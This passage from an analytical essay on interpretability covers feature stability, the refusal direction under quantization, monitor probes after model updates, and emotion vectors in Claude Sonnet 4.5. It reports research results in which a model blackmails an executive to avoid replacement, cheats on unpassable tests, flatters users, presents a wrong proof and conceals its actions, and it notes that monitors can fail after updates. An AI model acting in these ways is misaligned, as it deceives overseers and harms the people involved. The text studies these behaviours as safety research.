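Numbers are especially poor names for features. In one pair of dictionaries from Paulo and Belrose, feature 1817 in the first and feature 66 in the second both respond to adverbs such as "often" and have almost the same direction. "Feature 1817" identifies a feature only within a particular dictionary, just as "hidden unit 1" identified a unit only within a particular arrangement of the network.

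A verbal description such as "the feature for adverbs of frequency" is easier to carry over to another dictionary, but that dictionary may have no feature that fits it. One of the dictionaries had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its best match in the other responded to fragments of words. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning does not guarantee that a feature will reappear. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

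Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

The features that reappeared were also the ones that mattered most for reconstructing the activations and predicting the next token. The unstable ones often responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. They did not reappear individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Two surveyors can similarly describe the same field with different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. A name for the region could therefore be stable even if names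 for the individual features were not.

The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, which may partly explain why their results differ. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that stability also depends on how many features may be active at once and how long training lasts. With 64 or 128 active features, stability rose during training, but with 256 it stayed near zero. A single run was also enough to predict fairly well which features would reappear.

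All these figures depend on when two features count as the same. Paulo and Belrose required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. This is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Gerasimov and colleagues use the same threshold, and so does *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026). Sharing a threshold makes the results easier to compare, but the exact cutoff is a convention, and two features 45 degrees apart are barely more similar than two features 47 degrees apart.

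### A noise floor for the refusal direction

Directions found by a difference of means do not depend on a dictionary, so they are easier to compare across numerical precisions. The best-known is the refusal direction. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and researchers compute this direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones.

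Researchers can test whether quantization changes the direction by computing it in both copies and measuring the cosine similarity. One published comparison on Llama-2-7B found 0.996, where 1 would mean the directions were identical. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, argues that nobody can interpret this figure without knowing how many requests the researchers used. Any such direction is estimated from a sample, and two samples give slightly different directions even in the same model.

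Varshney calculates how similar two estimates should be if only the sample has changed. Let δ be the length of the true difference between the two average activations, and σ the typical spread of individual activations around their average in each of d coordinates. A researcher has n requests of each kind, splits them at random into two halves, and computes a direction from each half.

1. Each half has n/2 requests of each kind. The average of n/2 activations has an error with variance 2σ²/n in every coordinate. Subtracting one average from the other doubles this to 4σ²/n.
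2. The two halves have independent errors that average zero, so the errors cancel in the expected dot product of the two estimated directions, which is δ².
3. The errors do not cancel in the squared length of each estimate. They add 4σ²/n for each of the d coordinates, which makes the expected squared length δ² + 4dσ²/n.
4. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, so it is approximately δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n).
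5. Dividing the top and bottom by δ², and writing ρ for δ/σ, gives 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Varshney calls this value the noise floor. It rises with the number of requests and the size of the gap between the two kinds of request, and it falls with the number of coordinates. The formula is an old one from statistics, but applying it requires ρ, which earlier studies of quantization had not reported.

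Varshney measured ρ as 61.33 at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model whose activations have 1,536 numbers. The quantization test used 89 requests of each kind, so κ = 89 × 61.33² / 1,536, or about 217.9. This gives a noise floor of 1/(1 + 4/217.9), or about 0.982, which means two halves of the sample should give directions about 11 degrees apart even though the model is the same. When Varshney split the requests in the full-precision model, the average cosine was 0.9825, very close to the prediction.

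Because the number of requests is missing, it is hard to tell whether the published cosine of 0.996 is above or below the floor. If Llama separates the two kinds of request as well as Qwen does in each coordinate, the floor would be 0.984 with 100 requests of each kind, which is below the published figure, and 0.997 with 512, which is above it.

### The 8-bit and 4-bit copies

Varshney then rounded the Qwen model's weights to 8 bits and 4 bits and recomputed the refusal direction in each copy. The formula assumes that activations are equally noisy in every copy, but rounding might make them noisier. Varshney therefore measured a separate noise level, or null, for each rounded copy by splitting the requests in half 200 times and averaging the cosines between the directions computed from the two halves.

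| | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the full-precision direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Angle between the two directions | Less than 1 degree | About 15 degrees |
| The copy's own null | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
| Varshney's conclusion | Within noise | The direction rotated |

Varshney counts a direction as rotated if its cosine is below the copy's own null by more than twice the spread of the 200 results. In the 4-bit copy, the null was 0.9803 and the spread was 0.0052, so the cut-off was 0.9699. The measured cosine was 0.9647, so the direction counts as rotated.

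The 8-bit cosine is well above the null because Varshney used the same requests to compute the direction in the full-precision and 8-bit copies, so the two estimates share most of their sampling error. The null compares estimates from different requests. If quantization changed nothing, the cosine between copies should therefore be higher than the null, which makes the rule conservative about declaring a rotation.

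The rule is cautious, so it can miss real changes. It would have counted a cosine of 0.975 in the 8-bit copy, an angle of almost 13 degrees, as "within noise". Varshney therefore reports only that the test detected no movement at 8 bits, not that the direction stayed the same. Still, the measured cosine of 0.9999 shows that the two computed vectors are nearly parallel, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to replace one with the other.

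The 4-bit result is more informative, but it comes from one layer of one small model with simulated rounding, and the cosine is only slightly below the cut-off. The choice of twice the spread is a convention, which Varshney acknowledges by calling the rule a decision rule rather than a calibrated test.

### Two readings of "the refusal direction"

"The refusal direction" can be a rigid name for the vector that researchers first computed in the full-precision copy, or a non-rigid description of whatever vector the difference of means gives in the copy under discussion. Varshney does not discuss how names refer, so applying Kripke's distinction here extends the paper.

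In the 8-bit copy, the two readings of "the refusal direction" are almost impossible to distinguish, because their vectors are less than a degree apart. In the 4-bit copy, the vectors differ by about 15 degrees. One engineer might say that the refusal direction rotated, and another that it stayed where it was but no longer separates harmful from harmless requests as well as a new direction does. Both could be right, because the first is using "the refusal direction" as a description and the second is using it as a name for the original vector.

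Let R be the vector from the full-precision copy and R4 the vector from the 4-bit copy.

| Statement | Is it true? | Could its truth have been different? |
|---|---|---|
| R is the difference of means in the full-precision copy | Yes, because this is how researchers picked out R | Yes, since other training would have given a different vector |
| R is the difference of means in the 8-bit copy | Nearly | Yes, since coarser rounding could have moved the difference of means |
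| R is the difference of means in the 4-bit copy | No, it is about 15 degrees away | Yes, since a gentler way of rounding to 4 bits might have left it closer to R |
| R is R4 | No | No, because two different lists of numbers could not have been the same list |

The first three statements are contingent because each contains a description that could have picked out a different vector. The researchers know the first is true from how they introduced the name "R", but they have to measure to find out whether the second and third are true. The last statement contains only rigid names, so quantizing the model differently could not have made it true. Different quantization could only have led someone to give the name "R4" to a different vector.

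R is not exactly the difference of means in the 8-bit copy either, because the cosine is 0.9999 rather than 1. Calling the direction "the same" there requires some tolerance, and small differences can add up over several updates, as they can with accuracy scores. Comparing each copy with the original is therefore safer than comparing it with the copy before it.

Sampling error makes a third reading possible. Two researchers who study the same full-precision model with different halves of Varshney's requests would get vectors about 11 degrees apart. If each uses "the refusal direction" to mean their own vector, they are talking about different things. But they might both mean the same thing, the true difference between the model's average activations on all harmful and all harmless requests, which each vector only estimates. This reading fits how scientists usually talk about measurements,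 although it requires them to specify which population of requests they mean.

None of these readings guarantees that the vector makes the model refuse. As with the German direction, part of it may only reflect what is in the input. Someone who uses "the refusal direction" to mean whatever causes refusals is identifying it by its role. To test whether this vector has that role, they would need to change the activations and see whether the model's refusals change.

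### Monitors after a model update

Companies face the same choice between an original vector and a description when they use internal states to monitor a model. A typical monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. The probe's weights are a direction, which researchers find by training the probe on labelled examples.

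*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update without retraining the probes. Each probe detected either harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, or requests that were unsafe rather than merely unsafe-sounding. Varying the layer and training sample brought the total to 2,520 cases.

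Quantization lowered the probes' AUC only slightly. In the 840 cases that involved only quantization, the typical drop was less than 0.01, and no probe fell below 0.70, the minimum Duan had set in advance for a useful probe. Fine-tuning lowered AUC much more. Depending on the method, between 43% and 54% of probes lost at least 0.05, and about 14% fell below 0.70.

The contrast does not depend on the exact cut-off for a serious drop. Duan varied it from 0.03 to 0.07, and at every setting fewer than 7% of the quantized cases qualified, compared with more than 35% of the fine-tuned ones. The proportion of features that survive 6-bit rounding is a less robust finding, because it nearly halves when the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

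Probes can keep working at 4 bits even if the best direction has rotated. At an angle of 15 degrees, a shift of one unit along the new direction is still a shift of 0.96 units along the old one. The probe test is also easier than the correlation test for features, because a probe only needs to tell two broad groups of text apart. The studies also used different quantization methods, and Duan's probe study included several gentler than plain rounding.

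AUC measures only how well a monitor ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, so it can stay the same even when an alarm threshold stops working. Suppose a monitor scores two harmless requests 1 and 2 and two harmful ones 4 and 5, with an alarm threshold of 3. If an update lowers every score by 3, the ranking is unchanged and the AUC is still perfect, but the alarm never goes off. In a simulation by Varshney, a shift like this left the AUC unchanged but cut the accuracy of a fixed threshold from 74% to 55%, close to guessing. A company that quantizes its model should therefore check its alarm thresholds as well as the AUC.

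Duan retrained probes on the fine-tuned models in 42 cases and typically recovered 98% of the performance lost to fine-tuning. The models still separated the two groups of text, but along a different direction. Under the rigid reading, "the personal-information direction" still refers to the original direction, which had stopped working as a detector, while under the descriptive reading it refers to the new one, which the company's old probe did not match.

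Duan also tried a repair that keeps the original probe. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, finds the linear map that best turns the new activations into the old ones, and applies that map before the probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUC. Without the old model or its saved activations, a company could not use this method and would have to train a new probe. Its "personal-information monitor" would then measure a different direction under the same name.

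## A case study of the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by a team at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The team named 171 vectors after human emotions. Because people already use these words for states of mind, readers could more easily conclude from the name "the desperate vector" that the model is desperate than conclude from "the German direction", a line in activation space named after a language, that the model is German.

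### How the team made the vectors

The team listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice, which makes 205,200 stories. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through what a character did, said and thought. The team then took four steps:

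1. They ran each story through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged the results over all 1,200 stories for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which removes what the stories have in common.
4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which those activations varied most, taking enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed from each emotion vector whatever part of it lay along those directions.

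Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the average for desperate stories is (5, 4) and the average across all emotions is (2, 0), the difference is (3, 4). If neutral text varies mainly in the first number, step 4 removes the 3 and leaves (0, 4) as the desperate vector.

This procedure gives a vector for each emotion at every layer. The team use the vectors from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model unless they say otherwise.

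### Tests on unnamed emotions and preferences

A vector made from stories might respond only to the vocabulary of fiction. To test this, the team wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. One is from a user who has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The team measured activations just before the model's reply, and each message tended to activate the vector for the intended emotion.

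Another test changed little except a number in the prompt, and it showed that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. A user reports taking some quantity of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activation along the "afraid" vector increased and activation along the "calm" vector fell. In a related message, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. There was no clear difference between the doses in the early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger one.

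The team also compared the vectors with the model's preferences. They had it choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, showing each pair in both orders, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess that here rises when an activity is chosen. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activation along the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity correlated with that activity's score at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74.

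To test for a causal effect, the team added emotion vectors to the model's activations while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point lead corresponds to winning about 77% of the time. Across 35 vectors, those that correlated more strongly with preference tended to change it more when added (r = 0.85).

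### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In one test of misbehaviour, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises the scenario as a test too often. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the executive 22% of the time.

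| Steering, at 5% of the typical length of an activation | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

Other vectors had less predictable effects. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

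The team also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they increased steering along the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one case with this steering, the model cheated in calm, methodical prose with no sign of desperation. When the team subtracted the "calm" vector instead, the model wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

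Adding the vector for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users inappropriately, and subtracting it made the model harsher. With "loving" added, the model encouraged a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters.

These experiments are good evidence that the vectors affect behaviour. They don't show that the vectors are the main cause of blackmail or cheating in ordinary use, and the team say many other representations are probably involved.

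### Whose emotion a vector tracks

The "desperate" vector activates when the model reads an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep his affair secret, and here it concerns the executive's desperation. It activates again when the model, as Alex, reasons that it has only seven minutes left, and this time it concerns Alex's.

The team conclude that the vectors are "local", meaning they track whichever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a story, the vectors track the characters' emotions and may return to the emotion in Claude's own replies afterwards. The model can still keep track of one person's emotion over a long text. When a passage describes two people with different emotions and later refers to one as "her", the vector for her emotion becomes active again. The model seems to retrieve the emotion when needed rather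 than keep it active throughout.

The team also looked for a persistent emotional state. They trained a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion from the model's activations, including in dialogues where the speaker was hiding it. The classifier chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. It was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% of the time when the speaker was discussing a neutral topic. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the team suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They said the model may still represent a lasting emotion in some other form, such as in the stored vectors it uses to process later tokens.

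In conversations, the team found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the emotion of the other party. The present-speaker vectors are much the same whether the user or Claude is speaking, and the pattern also appeared when the team replaced both with generic characters, so neither set is specific to the user or to Claude. The vectors made from stories are closer to the present-speaker set. "The vector for desperation" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether it represents the present speaker's desperation or the other party's.

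### The term "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans" under the influence of an emotion, where abstract representations of emotion concepts produce the patterns. They stress that having functional emotions does not imply subjective experience, and that the mechanisms may be very different from those in a human brain.

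In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" with "memory". Remembering is an experience for people, but nobody thinks a laptop has experiences because it has memory. Rust thinks a different word would probably have prevented confusion, though good alternatives are hard to find. The comparison explains what the team mean, but "desperate" lacks the established technical sense that "memory" has had for decades.

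In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object even to the functional claim. They argue that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation and reorganising how a creature deals with it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for an episode. They do not require a body or conscious feeling. They find partial evidence for the first function in Claude but think the second is missing, because the vectors only change what the model produces. They suggest that the team may have found representations of emotion concepts rather than the states those concepts refer to.

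Goldenberg and Gross's point about duration fits the original study's finding that the vectors are local. Their claim that nothing like attention changes is less certain. A language model performs the same sequence of operations for every token, but how much it draws on each earlier token depends on its activations. Adding the desperate vector could therefore make the model draw more on tokens about threats, and experimenters could measure whether it does. Goldenberg and Gross also argue that emotions in human brains have no consistent signature, so a consistent vector looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. This is reason to doubt that the model's states resemble human emotions, but by their own standard an emotion need not take any specific physical form.

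Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may track situations instead of emotions. People call a situation desperate when it leaves few options, so a representation of having few options would overlap with a vector made from stories about desperation. This overlap would explain why steering along the vector works.

Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model gave up on a proof it couldn't complete and presented a wrong one, its "desperate" activation fell and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" activations rose. Peiris thinks a change of situation explains this better than an emotion does, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied with wrong proofs when they haven't noticed the error. Stronger evidence is that vectors for an emotion, paranoia, and a personality trait, perfectionism,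 both made the model less likely to take destructive actions. A representation of a situation that calls for care would explain both effects.

Anthropic's report also describes episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Its researchers analysed these with sparse autoencoder features such as "avoiding suspicion", but the report gives no emotion-vector results for them. Peiris proposes measuring both the concealment features and the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors did not change while the concealment features were active, a company that monitored only emotion vectors would miss the concealment.

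### "The desperate vector" as a name and as a description

The rest of this case study applies Kripke's distinctions to the team's terms, though the team do not do so themselves. Let D be the vector that their procedure gave for "desperate" in Sonnet 4.5. "The desperate vector" can be a rigid name whose reference the procedure fixed as D. Like "the refusal direction", it can also be short for a description, "the vector that this procedure gives for 'desperate' in the model under discussion". In another model, a different vector can satisfy that description.

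The team use the phrase as a name when they compare Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, which trains a model to act as an assistant. They measured both versions with the same vectors and did not make new ones for the earlier version. Activations in the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training increased activation along vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy", and reduced it along "playful" and "enthusiastic".

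The team state that they assume the vectors keep their meaning across post-training. Without that assumption, if activation along the "playful" vector falls from 4 units to 3, the state may have weakened, or it may be as strong as before but point in a direction about 41 degrees away, since 4 × cos 41° is about 3. The correlations make a wholesale change in direction unlikely, but only new vectors from the earlier version could distinguish between these explanations for a particular emotion.

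As with the refusal direction, the description can pick out slightly different vectors even in a single model, depending on which stories and neutral dialogues researchers use. The team did not release its stories and dialogues, so anyone who repeats the procedure can at best find a vector that fits the same general description.

### Is functional desperation this vector?

Whether "functional desperation is D" could have been false depends on what "functional desperation" means. (Strictly, the state would be a high activation along D, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

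| What "functional desperation" means | Is it D? | Could the answer have been different? |
|---|---|---|
| The vector the team computed, used as a name | Yes, by stipulation | No |
| Whatever vector the procedure gives in the model under discussion | Yes, in Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, since other training could have given another vector |
| Whatever state makes the model under discussion act like a desperate person | Steering gives some evidence that it is | Yes, since another state could have had this effect |
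| The state that actually has this effect in Sonnet 4.5, used as a name | The evidence is the same | No |
| The pattern of behaviour itself | No, D only helps to produce it | No |

The fourth meaning would make the identity necessary a posteriori, like "water is H2O". Peiris's objection matters most for this meaning and the third, because a representation of the situation might be what drives the behaviour. The objection does not affect the first meaning, because D would still be D even if "desperate" were a misleading label, just as Greenland is still Greenland although most of it is ice.

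The last meaning is closest to the team's definition of a functional emotion as a pattern of behaviour, but usage varies. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that describing the model as acting "desperate" refers to "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity". *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) applies the term to the vector itself. It defines a "functional-emotion vector" as a direction estimated from text that conveys an emotion, and calls it functional if adding it changes behaviour. The change does not have to fit the emotion, so a "calm" vector that made a model write in capitals would qualify.

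### The ordinary word "desperation"

None of these meanings settles whether Claude is ever desperate in the ordinary sense. Researchers can stipulate what "functional desperation" refers to, but the meaning of "desperation" depends on how people already use the word to describe each other.

High activation along D is not enough to show that the model is desperate. D is active when the model reads the executive's email, but the desperate person there is the executive. Similarly, someone reading a novel about a desperate man thinks about desperation without being desperate. The model is a better candidate for desperation when it reasons as Alex and then acts on the apparent threat.

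Whether the desperation vector counts as desperation still depends on the disputes about "pain". If nothing could be desperation without feeling a certain way, as Kripke held for pain, the experiments leave the question open because they do not measure feelings. If the word names a role, as functionalists hold, the vector has part of that role, since it responds to threats and failures and makes extreme actions more likely. But human desperation also usually lasts and belongs to the person who is in it, so someone would have to decide how much of the role is enough.

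Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute mental states to language models, although further evidence can defeat it. They apply this to metaphysically undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, and recommend more caution about conscious experience. Desperation is hard to place in either group because people use the word both for a readiness to take risks and for a feeling. Grzankowski and colleagues also think we should take scientists literally when they describe models in mental terms, unless a more plausible reading is available. There is such a reading of "functional desperation", because the team defined the term.

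### Replications in other models

Among the 171 vectors, those for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, point in similar directions. The vectors differ most along an axis that roughly matches valence, or how pleasant people rate each emotion, and second most along one that roughly matches arousal, or how intense they rate it. Most replications have tested this structure, which researchers call the geometry.

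The fullest replication is Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories and ran them through the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has had no assistant training. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, used two smaller models and far fewer stories.

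| Model | Study | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sofroniew and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Hollowell | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | van der Ben and colleagues | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | van der Ben and colleagues | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 |

The valence axis appears in every model, but arousal is less reliable. When Hollowell used only 27 emotions in Gemma 2 27B, arousal usually stopped matching the second axis, so he does not count it as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues found correlations for arousal above 0.4 with stories written by Gemma, but no higher than about 0.2 with stories written by Apertus. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, also found valence and arousal in three open models, using the distances between emotions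 instead of steering vectors.

Hollowell found that in Gemma, most of the passages that activated the "desperate" vector most strongly had no relevant emotional content. They included contractions such as "don't" and a patent for a combustion engine. Each of the 171 vectors was still at least one standard deviation more active on its own stories than on ordinary text. A vector can therefore be useful for classifying long passages even if it doesn't reliably indicate the emotional content of a single word.

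The results on numerical precision seem to conflict. Hollowell recomputed vectors from a sample of the stories in a 32-bit format, and their average cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors was at least 0.99998. Running the model on different hardware made about as little difference. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared 16-bit models with 8-bit quantized ones and found that their emotion geometries correlated at only 0.53 for a Llama model and 0.22 for a Mistral model. This may be because Hollowell's model read fixed stories, while Jeong's models wrote their own, so one changed word early on could lead to different stories and therefore different vectors.

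*Gemotions*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the procedure on a 4-bit copy of Gemma4-31B, using 171,000 stories. The strongest axis matches valence at all 11 layers tested, but the second separates hostile emotions from tranquil ones and does not match arousal cleanly. The project also repeats the blackmail test, with 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed 86% of the time without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added.

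The project describes this as a causal effect, but the evidence is weak. If steering did nothing, a gap as large as that between 91% and 82% would still occur about 6% of the time, and the three-point rise for "desperate" could easily be chance. Without a full-precision copy for comparison, we also can't tell whether quantization weakened the effect. Steering worked better in an easier test in Jeong's earlier paper, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), where a separate classifier confirmed the intended emotional effect in 37 of 40 scenarios.

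### Similar geometry and shared reference

The replications show that different models arrange emotion vectors in similar ways, but this doesn't establish that "the desperate vector" refers to the same thing in each model. Different things can be arranged in the same way, just as three towns in France and three in Chile can form triangles of the same shape.

If the phrase names D, it cannot refer to a vector in Gemma, however similar the geometry is. Activations have 4,608 numbers in Gemma 2 27B and 5,376 in Gemma4-31B, so even those two models cannot share a vector. If the phrase is a description, a different vector can fit it in each model, and similar geometry is evidence that the procedure found comparable things.

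In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) tested how well emotion vectors in one model can be matched with those in another. He used six Gemma 2 models of three sizes, with and without assistant training. For each pair of models, he used four fifths of the emotions to fit a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, so that one model's "desperate" vector, for example, would map close to the other's. He then applied the map to the remaining emotions. In every pair, a mapped vector was typically closer to the correct emotion's vector than to any of the other 170.

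However, the same test worked even better on vectors made from the models' embedding tables, which hold the fixed numbers each token starts with before any layer runs. Much of the geometry therefore reflects how the words in emotional stories are related, and two models could share it while using their emotion vectors quite differently.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors show that similar geometry is not enough for shared reference. The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors have nearly the same geometry, but the two sets are almost at right angles to each other and represent different people's emotions, so the model's two "desperate" vectors do not represent the same thing. Van der Ben and colleagues found something similar across the layers of Gemma-4-E4B, where the overall geometry stayed fairly stable through the middle of the network while the valence axis moved.

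Geometry is also a poor guide to behaviour. Jeong compared a Qwen model and a Llama model that had opposite profiles on tests of compliance, yet their emotion geometries had a correlation of 0.81. If "the desperate vector" means whatever pushes a model towards desperate acts, checking whether two models share it requires steering each one and comparing the effects. In the blackmail test, adding the vector raised the blackmail rate by 50 percentage points in Claude but only 3 in the 4-bit Gemma, which already blackmailed in most trials, so its rate had little room to rise.
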